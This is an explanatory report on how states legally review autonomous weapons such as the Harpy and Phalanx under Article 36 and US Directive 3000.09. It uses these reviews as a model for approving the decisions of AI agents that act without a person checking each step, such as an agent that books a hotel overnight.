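# Legal weapons reviews as a model for approving the decisions of AI agents

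## Weapons that choose their target after launch, and why they are compared with AI agents

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a party may attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to assess whether they could lawfully use a new weapon before they use it. Lawyers call this assessment a weapons review. With most weapons, the reviewer can assume that a person will pick each target. Some weapons, however, pick their own targets after launch, so the people who approve them must judge strikes whose targets nobody can yet name. These weapons are compared with AI agents because anyone who lets an AI system spend money or send messages overnight must also approve actions before knowing exactly what they will be.

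### One weapon and its flight

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits. It is a loitering munition, meaning that it can circle over an area while it searches for a target. It attacks the radars of air-defence batteries, and IAI says a crew can launch it without prior intelligence on the radars' locations. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari explains that the Harpy flies to a designated area and orbits there, searching for radar emissions. Its software compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures. The aircraft dives once a match is confirmed. If the radar stops transmitting, the aircraft breaks off the attack.

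The newer Harpy NG can loiter for nine hours, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a catalogue from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY NG* (2025), advertises a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system", but Boulanin and Verbruggen also record a mode in which an operator watches and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

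Suppose a crew launches a Harpy at noon in its autonomous mode, and a radar starts transmitting at six. By launch, people have already classified active hostile radars as lawful targets, compiled the library of radar signatures, set how close a match must be, and defined the search area. At six, the weapon detects the signal, assesses the match, and selects one transmitter. Nobody in the launch crew chose that radar, and they may not know it exists.

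Launch here means activation, the last human act after which the weapon can act without a further human decision. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes autonomous weapons from ordinary guided ones solely by the order of activation and target selection. A person chooses the target of an ordinary guided weapon before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it.

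### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense defines it in nearly these words, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and object that it is too broad, because it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. The definition does not require AI, so even a purely mechanical device can qualify. This breadth is useful for a comparison with AI agents, because the definition depends on where human choice stops and not on how sophisticated the machine is.

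A target profile, the generalised pattern of sensor readings that triggers a strike, takes the place of a person's choice. It may be a radar signal, the sound of a hull, or the shape and speed of a type of vehicle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* notes that users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or precisely when and where it will occur. The object may also only resemble the class that the profile describes. In Sari's example for the Lieber Institute, the object detected may be an ice-cream van, even if everyone agrees that mobile rocket launchers, the intended class, are lawful targets.

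A guided missile locked on to a target that a person chose falls outside the definition, even if it can steer itself, follow a moving ship and correct its own errors. Some missiles do meet the definition. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone can be given an area and a type of target, armoured vehicles, instead of a particular vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it then searches the area on its own and uses radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings.

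Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the category, for a different reason. It may search satellite pictures and phone records and propose a building or even a person as a target, but a human operator makes the ultimate decision, as Wolf notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. This can be a weak safeguard. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that in some cases such tools may reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software proposes. Even then, a person makes at least one decision between the software's output and the attack.

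Governments have argued for years about exactly which weapons belong in this category. The chair of a group of government experts that met under a United Nations weapons convention told a later United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the disputed phrase "specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the phrase means a grouping that the attacking personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people determine only a class of targets and the system determines which members to strike, the system still falls within the group's definition.

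### The types already in use

Mines are the simplest autonomous weapons. A landmine's target profile may be no more than contact or pressure. The ICRC points out that armies have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with humanitarian consequences that led states to prohibit anti-personnel mines. A sea mine can have a much narrower profile. The American CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water and had a sonar that filtered out surface ships. In a war, it would have released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

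Sensor-fused munitions scatter small warheads that each find their own target. The CBU-105, an American bomb used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 of them over a group of vehicles, and each uses laser and infrared sensors to pick out an armoured vehicle. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions among autonomous weapons, but the US Department of Defense treats the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a person selected the group of vehicles.

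Loitering munitions like the Harpy are a cross between missiles and drones. Most need a remote operator. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four models in service that could find, track and attack targets fully autonomously, all of them Israeli. The United States developed its own autonomous model, LOCAAS, to search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Its tests went well, but defence leaders never fielded it. According to CNAS, they worried that it would strike unintended targets, especially if it searched a larger area or for a longer time.

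Ship-defence guns shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. The best known is the Phalanx, which the US Navy brought into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states have since adopted. It searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. A crew member can supervise these guns and cancel or suspend an attack.

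Vehicle protection systems do the same job for tanks, but with much less time. They detect an incoming rocket or missile and destroy it before it hits. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the system could stop one fired from within 10 metres. No person can approve a shot that quickly, and all 17 models in the catalogue run the whole sequence by themselves, though a crew on board can override the system or shut it down.

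Apart from mines, militaries have mostly kept these weapons within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against military objectives by nature, which are lawful targets because of what they are, such as warships, missiles and military radars. Civilians are usually absent or kept out, many of the weapons stay fixed in one place, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The limit on targets matters because other objects can stop being lawful targets without looking any different to a sensor. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to purely civilian service before the strike arrives. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries take an interest in more kinds of target and more kinds of place.

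### Three rules that bind the attacker

Humanitarian law does not regulate these weapons by how clever they are. What matters most for an attack is three rules, all addressed to people:

- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
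- Precautions: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must take feasible steps to spare civilians.

All three are easier to apply to a known target. A commander weighing the harm from striking a radar needs to know whether it stands in a desert or next to a block of flats, but the crew that launched at noon did not know where the radar was.

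### AI agents and the shared problem

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment account. A family might ask one to arrange a weekend away, give it the dates, a budget and a bank card, and go to bed. The agent compares trains and hotels, which affects nobody else. Overnight, the hotel it was about to book sells out, and it pays for a non-refundable room in the next town.

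That payment is a delegated decision, meaning one with outside effects that a machine makes after activation and no person checks first. The family activated the agent with their last message before bed. If the agent had instead listed the room for them to approve at breakfast, they would have made the decision themselves, as an officer does when software proposes a target.

The family approved the booking in the same sense that the launch crew approved a strike on a radar that was still silent at noon. Both had agreed to a range of possible decisions within limits. The crew's limits were an area, a library of signals and the hours of fuel on board, while the family's were the dates, the budget and what could be charged to the card. The stakes are very different, and an agent can do many more kinds of thing than a Harpy can, which is one reason to doubt how far the comparison goes. But in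 both cases someone must approve a set of decisions before anyone knows the particulars.

Lawyers disagree about whether a person can properly judge if an attack is lawful before the weapon has chosen its target. The ICRC thinks this is possible under strict limits, provided that whoever activates the weapon makes sure that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Sari objects that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, and that at activation there is no such object to classify yet. On this view, the machine has to do part of the legal work after launch, in a way that satisfies the duties of the people who launched it. The ICRC's position leads to tight limits on where, how long and against what a weapon may operate, while Sari's puts more weight on how well the machine performs.

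### Three layers of human decision

"Human control" is used loosely in both fields, partly because people can exercise control at different times. It helps to distinguish three layers.

| Human decision | Autonomous weapon | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the type | A state decides whether its forces may use this model at all, and under what conditions | A company decides whether its staff may use this agent at all, and with which tools |
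| Authorising one use | A commander sends one weapon to one area for a certain time | A user sets one task and hands over the accounts it needs |
| Supervising while it runs | An operator watches and can cancel an attack | Someone follows the agent's steps and can halt it |

A weapons review belongs to the top row. The reviewer never sees the particular battle, so the review can account for it only by setting conditions of use that limit the place, duration or type of target. The commander in the middle row must then follow those conditions.

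The value of the bottom row depends on how fast the machine acts and whether anyone is watching. The crew behind a Phalanx may have time to call off an attack. A tank's crew can switch off its protection system but cannot judge individual shots, and the original Harpy has no mode that lets an operator take part after launch. For such weapons, people have to exercise nearly all their judgement when they approve the type and when they decide to launch. The same is largely true of an agent that works while its user sleeps, even if there is a stop button on the screen.

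## How a state carries out a legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 is a single sentence, and it leaves each state to decide who reviews a weapon and how. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) offers practical, non-binding advice, drawing on the six national procedures that governments had made available by then. The practice is slightly older than the treaty, since Sweden and the United States had both set up formal reviews by 1974.

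### Article 36, phrase by phrase

The words "study, development, acquisition or adoption" mean that a state has to start reviewing a weapon when it begins to study it. The practical reason for starting early, according to the ICRC, is that buying a weapon can take years, and a state that discovers at the end that the weapon is illegal has wasted the money. The state also has to repeat the review as the project advances, because the weapon's design and expected uses change during development.

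In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) reads the word "study" in Article 36 broadly, to include research that a state pays a company or a university to do. Study can also include surveillance software for the police, from the moment the state identifies a military application. A review at the study stage can be lighter than one during development.

The word "acquisition" extends the duty to review to states that buy their weapons instead of building them. A buyer must carry out its own review and cannot rely on the opinion of the seller or of another government that already uses the weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) explains that states have different legal obligations and interpret even their shared obligations differently. The buyer may also plan to use the weapon in a way that the manufacturer never considered.

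The duty applies to any "weapon, means or method of warfare". A weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and the ICRC includes "non-lethal" ones. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a laser that marks targets. A method is a general way of using weapons or equipment, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones. The term does not cover the tactics of individual soldiers. Because the duty covers methods, a reviewer has to ask how the armed forces will use an object before judging it.

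A weapon counts as new if it is new to the state acquiring it. A missile that another army has used for decades still needs a review when a state first buys it, and a modified weapon may need another review.

The reviewer must determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". If a weapon would be lawful in a desert but unlawful in a town, the reviewer has to identify that difference. This requirement is the legal basis for placing conditions on a weapon's use.

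Finally, "any other rule of international law" extends the review beyond Additional Protocol I. The reviewer must check every relevant treaty the state has joined, as well as customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow consistently and regard as binding. Because states have joined different treaties, two of them can review the same weapon and correctly reach different answers.

The scope of this phrase is disputed. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, reports disagreement over whether human rights law applies alongside humanitarian law in armed conflict or whether humanitarian law replaces it entirely. Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom see value in considering human rights law, because soldiers on a peacekeeping mission may use the same weapon for law enforcement. Buchan would include it too, and gives the example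 of a mass surveillance system, which could interfere with civilians' right to privacy. Article 36 requires states to assess only whether a weapon is lawful, not whether it is efficient, ethical or worth its price.

### Where the weapon begins and ends

Before applying any rule, the reviewer has to decide exactly what is under review. This is easy for a rifle and harder for a system in which software performs many of the functions.

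Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, the Israeli defence against rockets and mortar shells, as one weapon, because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a target to engaging it. In Buchan's description, the system identifies an incoming projectile, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, and works out when it can be intercepted safely despite falling debris. It then makes the final decision to fire and adjusts the interceptor missile's course in flight. A lawyer who examined only the missile would learn almost nothing about how the system chooses targets.

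Under the usual test, the review of a weapon must take a component into account if it is an "integral element" of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have applied this test to targeting sensors. If a state buys and installs a sensor as part of a missile system, the review of that system must take the sensor into account.

Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, but it may still need a review. Buchan discusses three Israeli systems, relying on accounts by journalists and Human Rights Watch. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes. According to these accounts, people make the final decision to attack in each case.

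Buchan classes all three as means of warfare because they help operators find enemy fighters and structures, which directly affects Israel's ability to attack. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Buchan is arguing how Article 36 applies to such software, not describing an actual Israeli review.

Boulanin similarly argues that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information for use in targeting. A program that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate would normally not need one. The UK Ministry of Defence lists software for processing target data among what its lawyers must review. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so how a program is classified may determine whether American lawyers review it at all.

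### The tests, from specific bans to general principles

The ICRC recommends starting with specific prohibitions. Treaties or customary law ban poison, chemical and biological weapons, bullets that expand in the body, lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and weapons that injure mainly through fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Other rules only restrict how a weapon is used, as with incendiary weapons. British and Norwegian reviewers also consider likely changes in the law, which reduces the risk of buying a weapon that a treaty will soon prohibit. No treaty yet bans autonomous weapons as such, so a radar-hunting munition like the Harpy would probably pass this test.

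If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules. One of them prohibits weapons that by their nature cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". It protects fighters, whom an enemy may lawfully kill but may not injure in ways that serve no military purpose. The reviewer compares the expected wounds and death rate with the weapon's military advantage. States generally accept the rule but disagree about how to apply it, and some also ask whether an alternative weapon is available. Autonomy makes little difference to this test, because the wound depends on the warhead whether a person or a machine chose the target.

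Autonomy matters much more when the reviewer asks whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon fails this test if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC tells reviewers to examine the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area that the weapon covers, and the danger that remains once its military purpose is over. In a Harpy, the targeting mechanism includes the library of radar signals and the software that compares detected signals with that library. Testing only how accurately the aircraft dives would not show whether it might dive at the wrong radar.

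A separate rule prohibits means and methods of warfare that can be expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the natural environment. The reviewer needs to know whether scientists have adequately studied the weapon's effects, how long any damage would last, whether it is reversible, and how it would affect civilians.

The ICRC also expects the reviewer to consider rules that depend on the particular attack, such as proportionality, as far as the weapon's characteristics allow. For example, if a bomb destroys everything within a very wide radius, the reviewer can already foresee that commanders will struggle to use it lawfully against a target in a crowded town.

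When no treaty or customary rule covers the weapon, the ICRC relies on the Martens clause, which first appeared in an 1899 treaty. Under this clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The ICRC thinks a weapon can fail a review on this ground alone. If so, the clause could severely limit autonomous weapons that target people.

Buchan rejects that reading, arguing that what states say and do does not support an independent test and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. For example, the United States told a meeting on autonomous weapons in 2015 that the clause does not itself prohibit any particular weapon. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that the clause is part of customary law, but Buchan cites two dissenting judges in that case for the view that it imposes an obligation of its own. A review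 body is therefore unlikely to refuse a weapon on this ground alone unless its government already shares the ICRC's view.

### What evidence the reviewer receives

Most of the evidence comes from the officials who are developing or buying the weapon. The ICRC says they should provide a full technical description, the intended types of target, data on accuracy and failure rates, medical evidence about likely injuries, and studies of environmental effects. A state that is buying the weapon should get this information from the seller before signing the contract.

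The reviewer therefore depends heavily on people who may want the weapon approved. Sellers in particular have a reason to exaggerate its accuracy. To counter this, the ICRC recommends that reviewers have the power to demand more information and order further tests. US Army rules already required developers to run experiments, including studies of wounds, when the army's chief lawyer requested them.

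Lawyers also need help to understand what they receive. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden gave the review to committees, and the Belgian committee included a military doctor. Australia and the United States gave it to a single official, who could consult experts.

Even good test results may not be enough to approve a weapon that uses modern AI. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a system that distinguished soldiers from civilians in every trial may have done so for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Buchan says the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout its use. If those limits would not be enough, the reviewer may have to reject the system.

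### Normal or expected use

A reviewer judges a weapon by its normal or expected use, meaning the circumstances in which the armed forces will ordinarily use it. The state does not have to foresee every possible misuse. Almost any weapon can be misused, as when a soldier aims an accurate rifle at a civilian. If reviewers counted possible misuse, almost every weapon would fail, and the review could not distinguish lawful weapons, such as rifles, from prohibited ones, such as poison.

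This is also the difference between a weapon that is unlawful by nature and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. Poison is unlawful whoever uses it and whatever the target, and so is a weapon so imprecise that it will inevitably hit civilians and soldiers alike. A rifle remains a lawful weapon even after a soldier breaks the law by shooting a civilian with it, and a review is not meant to prevent such unlawful use.

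A weapon's normal use includes how the military plans to use it, as well as what its designer intended. The ICRC asks reviewers to look at military doctrine, tactics and operating procedures, because these show how the weapon will be used on the battlefield. If an army buys a weapon designed for open country but plans to fight with it in cities, the reviewer has to assess it for cities.

A legal review traditionally examines whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and normally leaves distinction, proportionality and precautions to the people who use it. Autonomous weapon systems (AWS) make this division harder to draw because they carry out part of the targeting themselves. Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, concludes in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) that the review must therefore examine whether the system can do that part in compliance with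 the law.

With the Harpy, for example, a reviewer might not have to plan for a crew deliberately loading the library with the signals of civilian airport radars, because that would be misuse. But the review would have to address the possibility that a crew uses the right library and an approved search area, and the aircraft dives at an enemy radar next to a hospital. The weapon would then be doing what it was built to do, in circumstances the reviewer could foresee.

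### Approval, conditions and refusal

At the end of a review, the reviewer may approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The ICRC considers a refusal binding in substance, meaning that the state should stop developing or buying a weapon the law prohibits.

Conditions work only if the people who fight know about them, so the ICRC wants them written into the weapon's operating procedures or into the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and how they may use force. The reviewer can also demand a change to the weapon before approving it. Swedish rules provide for both conditions and changes to the weapon, and also allow the review body to urge the project's sponsors to consider a different weapon.

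Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. No general rule bans all incendiary weapons, but using them against people can violate the rule on unnecessary suffering. A reviewer should therefore allow such a weapon only against structures or vehicles with nobody in them. This condition is harder to follow than to write, because either the commander or the machine must be able to tell whether anyone is in a vehicle.

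Buchan also argues that a review should tell commanders how they can use a weapon lawfully, as well as approve or reject it. The reviewer has access to the test results and technical experts, while the commander knows the battlefield, so each has information the other lacks. Buchan calls the review a "dyadic process", meaning one that involves both of them.

Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. Tests show that it accurately distinguishes fighters from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse when it moves fast over rough ground in bad weather. Buchan's reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they send out the vehicle only in conditions that suit it. Unconditional approval would hide the difference in performance from commanders, while refusal would prevent the vehicle's use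 even in conditions where it performs well.

Guidance is more urgent when the danger comes from using a system as intended. The software Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes, so attacking them there endangers their families and neighbours. Buchan says that a review must warn commanders of this and require them to carefully assess civilian harm before each attack. It should also remind them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a less destructive weapon.

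This goes somewhat further than the traditional division of labour that Copeland describes, although the ICRC was already recommending conditions and comments for commanders in 2006. The risk is that a commander will treat a completed checklist as proof that an attack is lawful. But no reviewer can settle in advance whether the civilian harm in a particular attack would be excessive, and Buchan leaves that judgement with the commander.

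The argument is strongest for weapons that nobody can correct after launch, because a commander who then learns that the tests covered only good weather can do little about it. Buchan cites some participants in a 2023 expert meeting who similarly wanted users and their legal advisers to know which operational conditions and threats the reviewers had considered, partly so that they could recognise when a weapon needed another review.

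### The British and Australian procedures

National procedures vary widely. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes nine of them, based on governments' answers to a questionnaire. Britain fits its review into the ordinary process of buying equipment, and Australia has added a separate analysis for autonomous weapons.

Under the procedure the UK Ministry of Defence published in 2016, three military lawyers review new weapons, one each from the navy, army and air force. At the time, they belonged to the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a ministry think tank independent of the three services' chains of command. The centre became Defence Futures in 2024 and has since been restructured again.

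The lawyers review a weapon at three points: when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits fully to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. One lawyer follows the project throughout and receives test results, including those from live firing and computer modelling. The lawyer then sends a draft of the advice to the procurement team, mainly so the team can check that it describes the technology correctly. The final advice lists the evidence in footnotes, and a second lawyer must also sign it.

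If troops urgently need a weapon, the lawyers can give their advice orally and write a fuller version later. When they decide not to review something, they record the decision in a document called a "non-review". A new radio, for example, may not need its own review, but the lawyers still consider whether it changes the performance of the vehicle or aircraft that carries it enough that the vehicle or aircraft needs a review.

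Australia also ties reviews to procurement. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction* (2020) requires staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point, and it requires a legal review before a new weapon enters service. A revised guide followed in 2024. According to Copeland, one part sets out definitions and responsibilities, another explains the traditional legal tests, and the third adds a "functional review" for new technology, including autonomous weapons.

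A functional review concentrates on the software and the targeting tasks it performs. For each task, the reviewer identifies the legal rules that apply, the standard the system must meet, and the circumstances in which it will operate. The reviewer then obtains performance data and assesses the legal risk in each setting. Testers use realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. These tests may show that the system can perform a task lawfully in one setting but not in another. The reviewer also determines how much human control the system needs and confirms who is responsible for it.

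The Australian approach also covers more of a weapon's life. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law will require, then decide whether the finished weapon is lawful, and afterwards monitor it in service. Buchan doubts that Article 36 requires continuous review, as opposed to a new review after a significant change. In 2024, Copeland expected the Australian forces to test the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months. In March 2025, the Australian government convened a meeting in Geneva where officials presented their countries' practices, as recorded in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

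Australia and Britain can both approve a weapon with limits on its use. Australian reviewers can call a weapon "generally lawful" and list "employment considerations", while British reviewers can record limitations in their advice. The main difference is that the Australian procedure has more detailed instructions for autonomous weapons. It includes an instruction to test how targeting software applies the rules of targeting in different surroundings, which the British procedure published in 2016 lacks. British lawyers could still ask every question in a functional review, and their duty to examine targeting software gives them good reason to do so.

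## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

In the United States, many autonomous weapons need another approval besides the legal review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, gives this decision to three of the department's most senior officials. The department first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023.

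Besides the law, the officials have to consider whether commanders will have enough say over what the weapon does, how likely it is to fail, and what the consequences of a failure would be. They can reject a weapon that the lawyers consider lawful. The directive is mainly concerned with "unintended engagements", meaning force used against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders.

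### How the directive classifies weapons

The classification depends on who selects the target:

- Autonomous weapon system: once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system: it can do the same, but its design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- Semi-autonomous weapon system: its intended use is to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

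The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", according to a note from the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The 2023 version drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so a second piece of software could not be the operator.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, choose when to fire, and steer itself to the target, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The category includes missiles that lock on only after launch. Their crews use tactics and procedures that make it likely that the selected targets are the only ones in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a tank column they have located, and autonomous when they send it to search a valley for any tank.

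A specific target group must be a particular formation, not a class of targets, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. The United Nations expert group understands the term the same way. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a case that is still hard to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is doubtful whether a person selected those targets. If nobody did, the swarm is acting as an autonomous weapon and may need the senior review.

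The directive excludes some weapons that fit its definition. It excludes mines, so a sea mine like the CAPTOR would not need the senior review. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover software that attacks computer networks on its own, which is perhaps the closest military counterpart to an AI agent.

### The two approvals

The officials decide once before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development starts at Milestone B of the purchasing process for major programmes, and after a preliminary design review for others. The first decision comes later than the study stage, when Article 36 reviews begin. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I and requires legal reviews under its own rules. Fielding means making a weapon available for operations rather than for tests or exercises. A prototype that the department sends to a combat unit counts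 as fielded.

Three officials must approve at each stage. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are involved in both stages, and the third official is a different under secretary each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
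| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Demonstrations have shown that the equipment, training and doctrine allow this |
| Failures | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including possible enemy interference | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can quickly reprogramme the system |
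| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Officials base the first approval mostly on designs and plans, and the second on demonstrations and test results. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports these officials. It also advises weapons programmes when it is unclear whether they need the review.

Two of the standards leave a lot to the officials' discretion. The directive never defines "appropriate" human judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting. The briefing adds that people can exercise judgement through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling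 it manually.

Officials have sometimes described the requirement as stricter than it is. One told the Washington news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive an operator has always been "in the loop". The directive does not require this, and an autonomous weapon is by definition one that can strike without an operator in the loop.

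The directive also leaves its standard for failures open. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but the directive gives no figure. The officials therefore have to judge how much risk is acceptable for each weapon, and they can use test results to inform that judgement but not to replace it.

### Finish in time, stop, or ask

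Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must complete their engagements within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intended. If a weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search a valley for two hours. If it has found nothing by then, it must either stop or, if it still has radio contact, ask for more time. The same rule would suit the agent that was booking a hotel overnight. If it found no room within the family's dates and budget, it would either give up or wake someone to ask what to do.

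The directive sets no maximum number of hours or square miles. The people who use the weapon set the limits, and a time limit that suits their plan may still be too long to be lawful if the situation on the ground changes quickly. The rule also works only if the machine can detect that it has reached a limit. This is easy for time and place, which require only a clock and a satellite position, but much harder for the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that the Department of Defense adds, which could include a condition that no civilians are nearby.

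The officials must check the design for this behaviour before formal development begins. The list for the fielding decision does not include this check, but the directive's general policy requires enough testing to give confidence that the finished weapon behaves this way.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four classes of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
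- Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. They may select only materiel, such as missiles, and not people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as a device that jams electronics.

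A weapon exempt from senior approval still needs a legal review, realistic testing and a design that allows for human judgement. Department guidance must also require staff to document why the weapon is exempt. Commanders must get senior approval before they use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

The first exemption depends on what the department intends a weapon to do, not on everything it could do. Just Security describes the Altius, a family of drones made by the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each engagement. A drone like this can qualify as semi-autonomous even if little more than a software setting and an operating procedure keep it from being autonomous.

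In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any official who takes part in it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. But the waiver covers only the senior review, because other parts of the directive require the legal reviews and tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

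### The Phalanx and the Harpy

The directive includes a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs the senior review. Its questions cover the four exemptions and whether an earlier senior approval already applies to the weapon. A yes to any question is enough to skip the review.

If the US Navy proposed the Phalanx, the gun that defends ships against missiles, as a new weapon today, no earlier approval would cover it. It would not count as semi-autonomous either, because it selects its own targets. But it would be exempt because a crew member supervises it and it shoots at incoming missiles to protect a ship with people on board from an attack that may be seconds away. The navy could therefore buy it through the ordinary process. The third exemption would apply if the gun were mounted on an uncrewed ship. The gun would lose its exemption if it were set to fire at people, because the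 exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on materiel.

If the United States proposed to buy the Harpy, the weapon would need the senior review because of its autonomous mode. It meets none of the conditions for avoiding that review. In that mode it is not semi-autonomous, because its library of radar signals describes a class of targets and not a specific group. It also hunts for radars instead of defending a base or a vehicle, and its warhead is explosive. The newer Harpy NG would need the review too, even though an operator can supervise it in one mode, because the directive requires approval for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

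The department requires both approvals only for weapons it develops and then fields. Because the Harpy already exists, the officials might consider it only once, before fielding. They would want to know whether engineers could correct the signal library quickly after a mistake, and whether training and doctrine prepared crews for cases like the radar next to a hospital. The directive also calls for clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The original Harpy's operators have no role after launch, which might count against it, but the directive does not plainly require a way to recall every weapon in flight.

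### What is known about the reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The lack of cases makes it hard to judge how strict the review is. The exemptions cover defensive systems like the Phalanx, and forces can run many newer weapons in a semi-autonomous mode.

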